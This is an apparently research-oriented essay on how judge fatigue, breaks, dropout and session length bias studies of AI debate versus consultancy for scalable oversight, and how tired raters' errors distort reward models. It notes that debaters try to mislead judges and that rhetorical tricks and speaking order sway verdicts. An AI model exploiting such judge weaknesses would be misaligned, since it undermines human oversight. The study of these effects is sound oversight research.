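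With random breaks and start times, every judge has a different history, and simple averages no longer suffice. A mixed model can handle this. It is a regression that estimates effects shared by everyone while allowing individual judges and cases to differ. For the probability p that judge j gives a correct verdict on case i, it might be

ln[p/(1 − p)] = α + uⱼ + vᵢ + βN − γS + τₕ.

The left side is the log-odds of a correct verdict, which is 0 at 50% accuracy and about 0.85 at 70%. The term α is the starting level for an average judge and case. The term uⱼ is how much better or worse this judge is than average, and vᵢ is how much easier or harder this case is.

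N is the number of all the cases the judge has judged before this one, so β measures learning. S is the number of cases since her last break, so γ measures tiredness. τₕ allows accuracy to differ between half-hours of the day. Joan's gains and losses in the worked example correspond to a β of about 0.010 and a γ of about 0.015.

If everyone works through a single session without a break, N and S are always equal. The two terms then reduce to (β − γ)N, and we can estimate only the difference between β and γ. A second day helps, because Joan begins it with an N of 40 and an S of 0. But if she starts at the same time every day and never takes a break, we can't separate the effect of S from that of the time of day. Randomizing breaks and start times solves both problems.

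The simple version assumes that every break removes all tiredness. If that is doubtful, researchers can add a term for the hours already worked that day and let the effect of a break depend on its length. They should also let γ vary between judges, because otherwise a few people who tire quickly could make the average look more certain than it is. In a consultancy, they should estimate the effects separately for right and wrong AI answers.

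Practice may also change how quickly people tire. Brown and colleagues randomly assigned some of their 1,636 pupils to spend 10 to 20 extra hours on maths problems or demanding games. This training hardly changed results at the start of later tests but reduced the decline in results during those tests by about 22%, even on a listening test unrelated to the training. The chance to win toys raised results at the start but did not reduce the decline.

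Sapienza, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Individual performance in team-based online games*, found a similar pattern in League of Legends records. Players' success fell during a session, but less for experienced players. This is weaker evidence, because people who tire easily may have quit the game before they became experienced.

If judges also learn to sustain their performance for longer, β and γ alone will not capture this. A judge in her sixth week might start each afternoon no better than before but decline more slowly. Adding an N × S term would account for this change.

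### How many judges would it take?

Researchers can estimate the number by simulation before they recruit anyone. They choose the smallest effect worth detecting, simulate judges and cases that vary by realistic amounts, and apply the planned schedule of breaks. They then generate random verdicts from the model's probabilities and run the planned analysis. They repeat this a thousand times or more, and the share of runs that detect the effect estimates the study's power.

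In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues used simulation to choose their sample of 106 people, which gave them a 90% chance of detecting an increase of four correct answers out of 48. Other simulations could usefully start from the standard deviations they found, which on the log-odds scale were 0.29 between participants and 0.85 between questions. Those figures describe stated probabilities, not right or wrong verdicts, but they suggest that cases differ far more than judges do. In a study with few cases, a run of hard ones could easily look like fatigue.

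Several verdicts from one judge also provide less information than the same number from different judges, because one person's verdicts tend to resemble each other. To allow for this, Andersson and colleagues divided their planned number of calls by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of calls per nurse and ρ is the correlation between calls to the same nurse. With 150 nurses, ten calls each and a ρ of 0.05, the 1,500 calls were worth about 1,000 independent ones.

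The same adjustment gives a rough estimate of how many judges Joan's example would need. Suppose all the judges complete 40 cases, then half of the judges take a break, and then everyone judges ten more. If the break restores people completely, accuracy differs by 12 points between the groups, and a study with about 32 judges in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the break removes only half of their tiredness, the difference is six points, and each group needs about 135 judges for the same chance.

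That second study would need 13,500 verdicts, more than twice as many as Khan and colleagues collected in all their experiments. Most of these verdicts would serve only to tire the judges. If each judge worked one session with the break and one without, in random order, about 90 judges would be enough. Both figures are probably too low, because the calculations leave out differences in how quickly people tire and how hard the cases are.

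### When judges leave

Suppose ten judges neither learn nor tire. Five are right 80% of the time and five are right 60% of the time, so the average is 70%. If four of the weaker judges leave halfway through, the average rises to 77%, and a graph of accuracy against cases judged would slope upward even though no judge had improved.

Steyvers and Benjamin (2019), in *The joint contribution of participation and performance to learning functions*, looked for this effect in records from the brain-training website Lumosity. For one memory game, they compared people who quit after 15 to 25 games with people who played at least 60. Around the fourteenth game, players in their seventies who would soon quit got about 31 answers right per game, compared with 37 for those who stayed. Among players in their twenties, the two groups hardly differed.

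The bias from people leaving early can also go the other way. In a rule-switching game, players in their twenties who left early were slightly better than those who stayed, so their departure would have hidden some of the group's learning.

The judge term in the mixed model, uⱼ, handles the simplest version of the problem because it allows for lasting differences between judges. It helps less if judges leave when they begin to tire, because those who remain are the ones who tire least, and the estimate of γ will be too low.

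Steyvers and Benjamin fitted a learning curve to each person and extended it past the point where that person stopped. Researchers can do the same for judges, or they can model a judge's accuracy and her chance of continuing together. Either way, they have to make assumptions about the verdicts judges would have given if they had continued.

A simpler check is to compare people who drop out with people who stay, while both are still taking part. *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* compared each of the 19 people who dropped out of an experiment lasting many days with the 94 who finished, over the same days. Only one of the 19 was in the most extreme 5%, about as many as chance would produce. This suggests that the dropouts behaved much like the others before they left, but it can't show how they would have behaved later.

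Keeping people from leaving is better still, and higher pay seems to help. *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research* found that, in an online learning experiment, the amount of pay had little effect on how quickly people learned but a large effect on how many dropped out.

### Feedback and changes during the study

The feedback that Michael and colleagues gave after every debate makes fatigue harder to measure, because it can both teach judges and rouse them.

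Researchers could separate learning from fatigue by randomly assigning some judges to see the correct answers immediately and others only at the end of the day. If the first group does better during the afternoon but both groups do equally well the next morning, the immediate answers would seem to have kept judges alert without teaching them more than the delayed answers did. Researchers could also measure how much judges learn from practice alone by adding a third group that never sees the answers.

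Random breaks don't help if the study changes over time. Michael and colleagues added consultancy partway through, so some judges had a good deal of practice before their first consultancy. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judging claims about COVID-19 completed an average of 8.8 debates and 6.6 consultancies. That difference in practice is probably too small to explain much of the ten-point gap in accuracy between the two protocols, but including N in the analysis would adjust for it.

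Recchia and colleagues changed the instructions and bonuses between two waves of participants. In the first wave, people who received the AI's research questions were right 72% of the time, compared with 74% for those who did not. In the second wave, the figures were 75% and 74%. The new instructions and bonuses may explain the change, but so may the new participants or chance.

Researchers should keep the same version of the AI and the same rules throughout, so that they don't mistake the effect of a change in either for a change in the judges. If they have to change something, they can introduce it for a random half of the judges first. They can also set aside a fixed set of debate transcripts at the start and give judges a few of them each week. If accuracy changes on the new debates but not on these, the cause is probably a change in the AI or the cases rather than in the judges.

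## How long should sessions be, and do breaks help?

Nobody seems to have tested whether judging six AI debates, resting for twenty minutes and judging six more is a good schedule, so anyone planning such sessions has to rely on research into other work. Most of that research supports taking breaks, but the findings differ on how much breaks help and how often people need them.

### Rest or a change of task?

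Ariga and Lleras (2011), in *Brief and rare mental "breaks" keep you focused*, suggested that people may not need to rest. They asked people to remember some digits while doing a visual monitoring task. Performance fell steeply among people who recalled the digits only at the end, but brief switches to the digit task seemed to prevent the decline. The researchers argued that a goal fades if it stays active too long, and that a short interruption renews it. In an Illinois News Bureau announcement, Lleras advised people to give themselves brief breaks during long tasks, such as studying for an exam.

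Helton and Russell (2012), in *Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused*, disputed this after finding that a brief interruption without rest did not prevent the decline. They then compared rest with several other activities in two larger experiments, reported in *Rest is best* (2015). Students watched for ovals that appeared slightly further from the centre of a screen than usual. After a few minutes, they stopped for about 105 seconds before resuming.

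The second experiment had 521 participants. The table gives their sensitivity on a scale called A′, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Activity during the interruption | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after |
|---|---|---|
| Resting | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Remembering letters | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Watching for a rare letter | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Remembering positions | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Carrying on with the ovals | 0.87 | 0.83 |

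Only the improvement after rest and the decline without interruption were statistically reliable. In the first experiment, with 266 students, those who switched to watching for letters declined about as much as those who continued the same task. A change of task may therefore help a little, especially if the new task is very different, but rest helps more.

If the same is true of judges, moving Joan from debates to consultancies would not give her much of a rest, because both involve close reading. Routine filing might be better, and doing nothing might be better still. But unlike the students, Joan works at her own pace, so she may have less to recover from.

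### Short breaks from demanding work

*Give me a break!*, a meta-analysis of breaks shorter than ten minutes, found that these breaks left people less tired and more energetic. Performance improved in clerical and creative work but not reliably in cognitively demanding tasks, and longer breaks helped performance more. Online workers paid by the task may complete more tasks if they take breaks, but that doesn't show they judge each task better.

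Other researchers have found that breaks help during demanding work. Steinborn and Huestegge (2016) reported in *A Walk Down the Lane Gives Wings to Your Brain* that rest helped people doing mental arithmetic. In a classroom experiment described in *Sustaining student concentration*, students averaged 65% on quizzes when they had very short breaks and 56% when they did not.

The classroom breaks seem to have delayed the decline in scores more than they prevented it. The first clear drop came at the fifth quiz with breaks and at the third without. Over the twelve quizzes in a session, scores still fell from 81% to 56% with breaks, compared with 83% to 52% without.

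The benefit of a longer break may also wear off quickly. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control*, a review of controllers' working hours, cites two studies in which attention improved only for the first half hour after a break. If that applied to Joan, her twenty minutes of rest would help with the seventh and eighth debates but hardly at all with the twelfth. Two ten-minute breaks might suit her better, although nobody has compared the two schedules for this kind of work.

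The time of the break matters too. Schumann, Steinborn and colleagues (2022), in *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World*, describe a fairly consistent dip in performance after lunch, especially after a heavy meal. Joan starts at one o'clock, so she might begin at a low point, and her performance might then seem steady even if the work was tiring her. Schumann and colleagues also conclude that, despite many papers on rest, researchers still can't answer fundamental questions about it.

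### Limits for baggage screeners and air traffic controllers

European rules allow airport staff to inspect X-ray images of baggage for only 20 minutes at a time. They must then take a 10-minute break or move to another job at the checkpoint. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, reports an airport security expert's view that the limit probably came from laboratory vigilance experiments, not from research on baggage screening.

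In *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (2020), Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger had professional screeners inspect simulated baggage for an hour. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes and the other worked without breaks. Detection performance did not fall in either group, but the breaks reduced distress.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues then tested longer sessions at a working airport (*Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, 2023). They allowed 22 screeners to work for up to an hour, while another 19 kept to sessions of about 20 minutes. Over four months, both groups caught about 86% of the threat images that the airport projected as tests. In the group with longer sessions, detection held steady at low and average workloads but fell as sessions went on when screeners had many images to inspect per minute.

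This is weak evidence about a full hour of screening, because the screeners could stop when they felt tired and their sessions averaged only 35 minutes. In a survey, they said that screening became difficult after about 39 minutes on average and that about 32 minutes would be ideal. Buser and colleagues suggest considering a limit of 30 to 40 minutes.

The present limit may still be sensible at busy times. Buser and colleagues describe a study at another airport in which screeners under a heavy workload caught 94% of projected threats at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. Most of that decline came after 20 minutes, when European screeners have to stop.

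The rostering review says that air traffic controllers need a break after every two hours of continuous work. It bases this on the general finding that people supervising a system get worse over time, and it notes that the evidence on how long breaks should last is conflicting. The European limit for baggage screeners, who also watch a screen for rare dangers, is only 20 minutes. A planner could therefore justify very different sessions for Joan depending on which profession they copied.

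### Two-hour sessions of scoring speech

The most relevant evidence on session length comes from people who score recorded answers in a spoken English test. They follow what someone is saying and judge its quality, which is closer to Joan's work than looking for weapons is. *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters when scoring speaking responses* (Ling, Mollaun and Xi, 2014) compared 72 raters on four schedules, which differed in total scoring time per day and in how long raters worked without a break.

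The raters scored about 14,000 answers. Of these, 5,446 (about 76 per rater) already had an agreed true score, so the researchers could measure accuracy directly. Raters with shorter shifts or shorter sessions were on average more productive, accurate and consistent. Those who worked six hours a day in three two-hour sessions were the most accurate and consistent.

This suggests that people can judge spoken answers reasonably well for two hours at a stretch, and that shorter sessions don't necessarily reduce output. The study compared only four schedules, so it doesn't show that two hours is the best length. Scoring accuracy was also high overall. A debate takes much longer to judge than a recorded answer, and one of the speakers is trying to mislead the judge, so Joan's accuracy might decline sooner.

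### Feedback and rewards

Regular performance feedback can reduce a decline in vigilance without any extra rest. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* tested this first with 595 students who watched for a target character for nine minutes. Everyone had a ten-second pause after each of five blocks, but only half saw their accuracy score during the pause. Among students who got no feedback, the average fall in sensitivity (d′) from the first block to the last was 0.6 times the standard deviation of the students' individual changes. Sensitivity did not fall among those who got feedback.

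Part of the difference arose because students improved just after seeing their first score. From the second block onwards both groups declined, but the group with feedback declined about half as much. The decline was also smaller with feedback in the 18-minute version described earlier.

A third experiment, with 281 students at a more selective university, found no benefit from feedback. These students had done better on reasoning tests, so the researchers checked whether the effect of feedback depended on reasoning ability. Across the first and third experiments, feedback helped the students with the lowest reasoning scores most and those with the highest hardly at all. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and the universities may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that feedback may do little to keep judges alert if they were recruited for their academic ability.

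Feedback is also harder to give in debates. The students received a score based on 90 trials, but Joan might see only four planted items in an afternoon, so her score would depend heavily on luck.

The effect of rewards seems to depend on how they are structured. Esterman, Grosso and colleagues (2016), in *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*, had 36 people do two versions of a ten-minute task in which they pressed a key for pictures of cities but not mountains. In both versions they could keep up to $18. In one, they lost 25 cents for each mistake, and performance declined as usual. In the other, they would lose the whole $18 if they made a mistake on one special picture, which they believed could appear at any time. Performance declined less in this version, mainly when people did it second.

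An earlier study by the same team found that small, continuous rewards improved performance throughout but did not reduce the decline. The chance to win toys had a similar effect on the Indian pupils. One explanation is that small rewards motivate people less as the remaining money shrinks, while a single large stake stays the same until the end. Researchers could imitate the large stake by telling Joan that one unidentified debate will decide a large bonus. They would need to test this first, because the experiment was small and short, and people may resent having so much depend on a single verdict.

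### Can training or willpower prevent the decline?

Sharpe and Tyndall argue in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that perfect vigilance is impossible, however well trained or motivated people are. They point out that attention fluctuates several times a second, that brain networks involved in mind-wandering also have useful functions, and that even experienced lifeguards perform worse within ten minutes. They conclude that designers should stop relying on willpower and give people technology that compensates for lapses. Mackworth found that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, which supports this conclusion.

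Elite soldiers and experienced meditators can sustain attention for unusually long periods, and the drug modafinil reduces the decline in attention. Sharpe and Tyndall reply to these apparent counterexamples that such people manage their attention better but still have lapses.

That reply defends the claim that nobody can be perfectly vigilant, but it doesn't show that performance has to get worse over a session. Someone whose attention lapses for a second every minute isn't perfectly vigilant, yet she could be just as good in her third hour as in her first. We can also learn little about a whole afternoon from fluctuations that happen several times a second.

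Several results suggest that decline is not inevitable. Feedback reduced it in two experiments, a large stake reduced it in another, and practice reduced it among the Indian pupils. The baggage screeners showed no decline at ordinary workloads. Training and incentives can apparently make some difference, though none of these results shows that people can keep going indefinitely.

In a more cautious paper, *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026) say it is an open question whether a fixed biological limit exists. They accept that motivation has a modest effect and argue only that employers cannot rely on it. They also note that there are no agreed, evidence-based limits on continuous monitoring. Their practical advice is sound even if there is no fixed limit, because it is easier to shorten a session than to motivate a bored person.

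### Accuracy or output?

Judges may be more accurate in shorter sessions, but less efficient because they need time to get started in each one. In an invented example, Joan spends 15 minutes warming up and then 15 minutes on each debate. She is 80% accurate on the first four debates, and then her accuracy drops two percentage points with each debate, from 78% on the fifth to 64% on the twelfth.

| Debates in the session | Total time | Average accuracy | Correct verdicts per hour | Correct verdicts per hour beyond guessing |
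|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 h 15 min | 80% | 2.56 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 1 h 45 min | 79% | 2.71 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 2 h 15 min | 77.5% | 2.76 | 0.98 |
| 12 | 3 h 15 min | 74% | 2.73 | 0.89 |

Four debates is the best of these session lengths for accuracy, and eight is the best for correct verdicts per hour. Nine would give a very slightly higher hourly rate than eight. Adding a debate raises that rate only if the debate yields correct verdicts faster than the session's average so far. The ninth yields 0.70 correct verdicts in a quarter of an hour, or 2.8 an hour, just above the average of 2.76. The tenth yields 2.72 an hour, which is below the average.

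However, counting correct verdicts makes long sessions look better than they are, because Joan could get half of them right by tossing a coin. The last column subtracts the verdicts she would be expected to get right by chance, and by that measure six debates is best.

Breaks involve the same choice. *Supplementary Short Rest Breaks and Task Performance* traces the search for "worthwhile breaks", which improve work enough to make up for the paid time they take, back to the late nineteenth century. Suppose Joan takes her twenty-minute break after six debates, recovers completely and needs no second warm-up. Her accuracy over twelve debates rises from 74% to 79%, but her correct verdicts per hour fall from 2.73 to 2.65. To avoid lowering her hourly rate, the break would have to last 13 minutes or less. But if we subtract the verdicts she would get right by guessing alone, even the twenty-minute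 break is worthwhile, because it raises her rate from 0.89 to 0.97 per hour.

Researchers could also rotate judges. If three people judged four debates each, they would average 80%, or 9.6 of the 12 verdicts correct, compared with 8.9 from Joan alone. Two extra warm-ups would add half an hour of paid time. Sharpe and colleagues recommend testing rotation, but they warn that people who share a monitoring job may each assume someone else will catch a failure. Changing judges only between debates would reduce that risk, because one person would still be responsible for each verdict.

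### Choosing a length by pilot

Researchers can replace the invented numbers with real ones by running a pilot:

1. Decide in advance how much accuracy they are willing to lose, and whether accuracy or output matters more.
2. Recruit judges from the same pool as the main study, and give them the same kind of debates, pay and feedback.
3. Randomly assign judges to sessions of, say, four, eight or twelve debates, with the debates in random order and any breaks at fixed points.
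4. Record accuracy at each position in the session, along with time spent, tiredness ratings and the number of judges who stop early. In consultancies, record accuracy separately for right and wrong AI answers.
5. Make a table like the one above from the results, choose a length, and check it on new judges before relying on it.

A pilot of ordinary size can detect a large decline but not a small one. In the example, Joan averages 80% on her first four debates and 67% on her last four. A pilot with about 45 judges, each completing all twelve debates, would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. To have the same chance of detecting the drop from 80% to 75% in the middle four, it would need about 270 judges. Both sample sizes are rough because the calculation assumes that verdicts are independent.

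The absence of a detectable decline therefore doesn't prove that a session is short enough. If 45 judges did equally well at the beginning and the end, the 95% interval would still include a drop of about eight points. Researchers who can't accept a loss that large need more judges or a shorter session.

It would be even harder to find the best length for each judge. Differences between individual baggage screeners explained more than five times as much of the variation in detection rates as time on task, workload, time of day and date combined. But Buser found that an airport needs about 100 projected threats per screener for a minimally reliable measure of individual performance. At twelve debates an afternoon, a judge would need nine afternoons to see that many planted cases, even if every debate were planted. It would be simpler to set a maximum for everyone and let judges stop earlier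 without losing pay.

We can't yet justify a fixed session length for judges of AI arguments, because nobody has measured how their accuracy changes over a session. Figures from other jobs range from 20 minutes to two hours, and even among baggage screeners the best length depends on how busy they are. It also depends on details of the study unrelated to attention. For example, if Joan needed 30 minutes to warm up instead of 15, the session with the most correct verdicts per hour would have twelve debates instead of nine. Two hours is reasonable to try first in a pilot, since the most accurate speaking-test raters worked in sessions that long, but there is too little evidence to make it a rule.

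## How far can tired judges distort a comparison of protocols?

Session length matters most when researchers compare two protocols, because they are measuring a difference in accuracy. Tired judges can shrink that difference, enlarge it or make one appear where none exists. Which of these happens depends on the kind of mistakes the judges make and on whether they are equally tired under both protocols.

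### Careless guesses

Suppose rested judges are right in 75% of consultancies and 83% of debates. Later, tired judges in both groups skim one case in five and guess. Half of those guesses are right, so measured accuracy is

0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 50% = 70% for consultancy, and

0.8 × 83% + 0.2 × 50% = 76.4% for debate.

The difference has shrunk from 8 points to 6.4, or 80% of its true size. The number of verdicts a study needs rises with the inverse square of the difference, so the shrinkage alone multiplies it by about 1/0.8² ≈ 1.56. The number rises further because verdicts vary more when accuracy is closer to 50%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the study would need about 750 verdicts per protocol, compared with 400 from rested judges.

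If both groups of judges guess equally often, a real difference between the protocols is harder to detect but on average keeps its direction. Unequal guessing is a bigger problem. If the debate judges guess in a fifth of their cases and the other judges never guess, the measured gap is only 1.4 points.

### Leaning towards one answer

A tired judge may also save effort by favouring one kind of verdict, such as accepting whatever the consultant says. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* gives a formula for this effect. If a share f of verdicts come from people in a state that makes a particular verdict more likely by δ, the overall rate of that verdict rises by fδ. For example, if tired judges give 20% of the verdicts and are 15 percentage points more likely to accept, the acceptance rate rises by 3 percentage points.

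Collecting more verdicts does not reduce this 3-point shift. With 100 verdicts, the standard error is up to 5 points, which is enough to hide the shift. With 10,000, it is at most half a point, so the shift is easy to see, but a researcher may mistake it for an effect of the protocol. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from AISI, similarly distinguishes random human error, which repeated sampling can overcome, from systematic error, which requires different questions or a different protocol.

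When tired judges accept more of the AI's answers, the effect on accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right half the time, an equal rise in acceptance of right and wrong answers leaves average accuracy unchanged. If it is right 75% of the time, a 3-point rise in acceptance of both raises accuracy by 1.5 points. The protocol whose judges more often gave up and accepted the AI's answer could therefore score higher.

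Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object that judge accuracy can reward blind trust when AI systems are usually truthful. They propose measuring

log(p₁) − log(p₀),

where p₁ is the probability the judge gives the true answer when the AI argues for it, and p₀ is the probability she gives the false answer when the AI argues for that instead. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the result is 0.29. If tiredness raised them to 0.9 and 0.85, it would fall to 0.06, and a completely trusting judge would score zero.

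In a debate, a judge might lean towards whoever spoke first or sounded more expert. Liu and colleagues found that judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side, which accused the real culprit, spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Rhetorical tricks, such as jargon and padding, moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used them. Each person judged only one debate, so long sessions did not cause these effects, and the study cannot show whether the effects grow as judges tire. Researchers can limit the distortion from speaking order by having the honest side speak first in half the debates, which would give an average accuracy of 52% on those figures. If it spoke first in 70% of them, the average would rise to 56% with no improvement in judgement.

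A study's rules can also bias its results. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewed 12 court cases each, with or without an AI assistant, and decided whether each case met a list of requirements. After ten minutes on a case, the software marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied. If reviewers slowed down, the only error that could occur on the requirements they didn't reach was counting an unmet one as satisfied. If one group ran out of time more often, the limit would also affect the comparison between groups. Recording those requirements as unfinished would at least make the problem visible.

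### When one protocol takes longer

Suppose two separate groups judge twelve cases each without a break. A consultancy takes 10 minutes and a debate takes 20, so one group works for two hours and the other for four. Rested accuracy is still 75% for consultancy and 83% for debate, and both groups lose r percentage points for each hour worked. Averaged over the session, consultancy judges have been working for one hour and debate judges for two, so the measured gap is

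(83 − 2r) − (75 − r) = 8 − r.

At two points an hour, the gap is six points instead of eight. At five points an hour, it is three. A study would need about 800 verdicts per protocol to have an 80% chance of detecting the six-point gap and about 3,500 for the three-point gap.

Accuracy would have to fall by eight points an hour for tiredness to hide debate's advantage completely. Debate judges would then finish their fourth hour at 51%, barely better than guessing. A decline that steep should be obvious to anyone who compares early cases with late ones, but a decline of two to five points an hour might not be.

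### Debate might be less tiring

Consultancies may tire judges more than debates do. Michael and colleagues report that their judges found consultancies with human experts considerably harder than debates, because they could not tell whether a consultant was lying or hiding something. The debates were also only 68% as long as the consultancies. The researchers suggest that debate could make judges more attentive.

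If consultancies took 20 minutes and debates 68% as long, the consultancy group would work for four hours and the debate group for about two hours and 45 minutes. Tiredness would then exaggerate debate's advantage, with a measured gap of 9.3 points if judges lost two points an hour and 11.2 points if they lost five. The gap would widen further if debate also slowed the hourly decline. Nobody has measured whether it does, and the similar rates of inattentive mistakes under the two protocols don't suggest it.

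Tiredness probably doesn't explain the whole ten-point advantage that Michael and colleagues found for debates between people. If it lowered accuracy by two points an hour, consultancy judges would have had to work five hours longer than debate judges, on average, before each verdict. At five points an hour, they would have had to work two hours longer. Such differences seem unlikely because participants could take their turns at any time. The changing mix of people and tasks could also have affected the gap. Debate helped too in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, where each person judged a single case, so its benefit does not depend on long sessions.

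### Equal cases or equal minutes?

Researchers can avoid unequal working time by giving both groups two hours, enough for twelve consultancies or six debates.

| Comparison | Loss per hour | Consultancy | Debate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested judges | None | 75% | 83% | 8 points |
| Twelve cases each | 2 points | 73% | 79% | 6 points |
| Twelve cases each | 5 points | 70% | 73% | 3 points |
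| Two hours each | 2 points | 73% | 81% | 8 points |
| Two hours each | 5 points | 70% | 78% | 8 points |

Comparing protocols over equal numbers of cases shows which works better when one person has to get through a fixed batch. The extra tiredness from longer debates is a real disadvantage there, and researchers shouldn't remove it from the result. Comparing them over equal minutes shows how accurate each protocol's verdicts are after the same amount of work. The gap stays at eight points here only because both protocols are equally tiring per minute.

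Neither comparison shows which protocol makes better use of a judge's time. In two hours, a judge whose accuracy fell by two percentage points an hour would get 8.8 consultancies or 4.9 debates right. After subtracting the verdicts the judge would get right by guessing, consultancy still leads by 2.8 to 1.9. Giving both protocols the same amount of time also leaves debate judges with half as many cases to learn from, which could hide some of debate's advantage among new judges.

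### Removing tired judges

Discarding judges who stopped paying attention can bias the comparison. If one protocol tires people more, a check during or after the session will remove more people from that group, and the judges who remain in each group will no longer be comparable.

Suppose consultancy and debate are equally good protocols. Each has 100 judges, of whom 50 have good stamina and are right 85% of the time, while 50 tire easily and are right 65% of the time. Everyone with good stamina passes the attention check, but 10 of those who tire easily fail it in consultancy and 30 fail it in debate. Once the judges who failed are excluded, average accuracy is 76% in consultancy and 79% in debate, so the exclusions have created a three-point advantage for debate.

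Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, show that excluding subjects who fail such a check can bias a result in either direction and by an unknown amount. They mention treatments of different lengths as a risk. Equal failure rates don't remove the risk, because different kinds of people may fail in each group. For example, the debate group might lose slow readers while the consultancy group loses people who are easily bored.

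They also repeated a survey experiment on support for a nuclear strike. The original researchers had dropped people who misjudged how much more effective nuclear weapons were than conventional ones in the scenario. With everyone included, a moderate advantage raised support about as much as a large one. The exclusions had hidden this because many of the people dropped had mistaken a moderate advantage for a large one.

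Dropping people who fail attention checks may also give a wrong estimate of the effect among attentive people. Nakamura and Imai allowed for errors in the checks used in an experiment on free speech. They estimated a larger effect among attentive people than in either the full sample or the group that passed.

Choosing which judges continue to a second phase can have a similar effect. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 68 people judged consultancies first. The researchers then chose 51 of them to judge debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. If those 51 were right 75% of the time under either protocol and the other 17 were right 60% of the time, debate would appear about four percentage points better even though it helped no one. Comparing the same 51 people under both protocols would remove this advantage, but they would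 still have judged the debates after the consultancies.

Aronow and colleagues recommend checking attention before the treatment begins. For judges, that could mean giving everyone the same practice case and excluding those who fail it before assigning the rest to protocols. This would catch people who never intended to read carefully, but not those who tire in the third hour. Researchers should therefore keep everyone who passes in the main analysis, including those who tire later, and report any analysis with later exclusions as a secondary result. Rules based on speed need care because Rettig and Blom (2024) found that they tend to misclassify fast readers as inattentive.

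Researchers should also decide in advance whether to match cases or minutes, when judges will take breaks, what happens when time runs out and when the study will stop. To judge the risk from fatigue, readers of the finished study need to know:

- how many cases judges completed under each protocol, and how long they worked in a day and between breaks;
- whether the same people used both protocols, and in what order;
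- how accurate early and late verdicts were under each protocol, with right and wrong AI answers counted separately in consultancies;
- how many people left or were excluded from each group, and when the researchers set the rule.

### Models trained on tired verdicts

A fair amount of random carelessness by raters does little harm to a reward model's accuracy. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on human preferences after randomly swapping some of the preferred and rejected answers. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. A guess agrees with a careful verdict half the time, so raters who guess on 20% of pairs should do roughly the same damage.

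However, accuracy can hide a weaker training signal. Wu also measured the average gap between the scores the model gave to preferred and rejected answers. For a small model, this gap halved when about 16% of labels were swapped, which is equivalent to guessing on about a third of pairs. For a larger model, it halved at about 33%, equivalent to guessing on about two thirds. As more labels were swapped, the small model's scores also became more closely tied to an answer's length.

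*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that a reward model trained with 25% random labels performed nearly as well as one trained on clean data. The drop was largest on reasoning and difficult conversations.

Tired raters are more likely to guess when two answers are hard to compare. In Wu's experiment, reversing the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the clearest 30% left it largely intact. The experiment overstates the effect of tired raters, since guessing would reverse only about half of the close pairs. Still, a low overall error rate is less reassuring if the errors fall mostly on difficult comparisons.

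*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that between 4% and 48% of labels are noisy in three public datasets of human preferences, and notes that disagreement tends to be greater on complex or ambiguous prompts. The estimates do not separate fatigue from misunderstanding or real differences of opinion, so we can't use them to work out how much better the labels would be if raters worked shorter shifts.

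A shared lean could do more harm than guessing. If tired raters prefer longer answers, the earlier 3-point shift might mean that they choose the longer of two equally good answers 53% of the time. According to the formulas in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, a reward model that learned this perfectly would score the longer answer about 0.12 higher. Training then multiplies the odds of the longer answer relative to the shorter one by

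exp(0.12/λ),

where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. With a λ of 0.1, those odds more than triple. This is an idealised calculation, and nobody has measured such an effect from tired raters. Public preference datasets usually omit time on task and breaks, so outside researchers can't check whether people's preferences changed towards the end of a shift.
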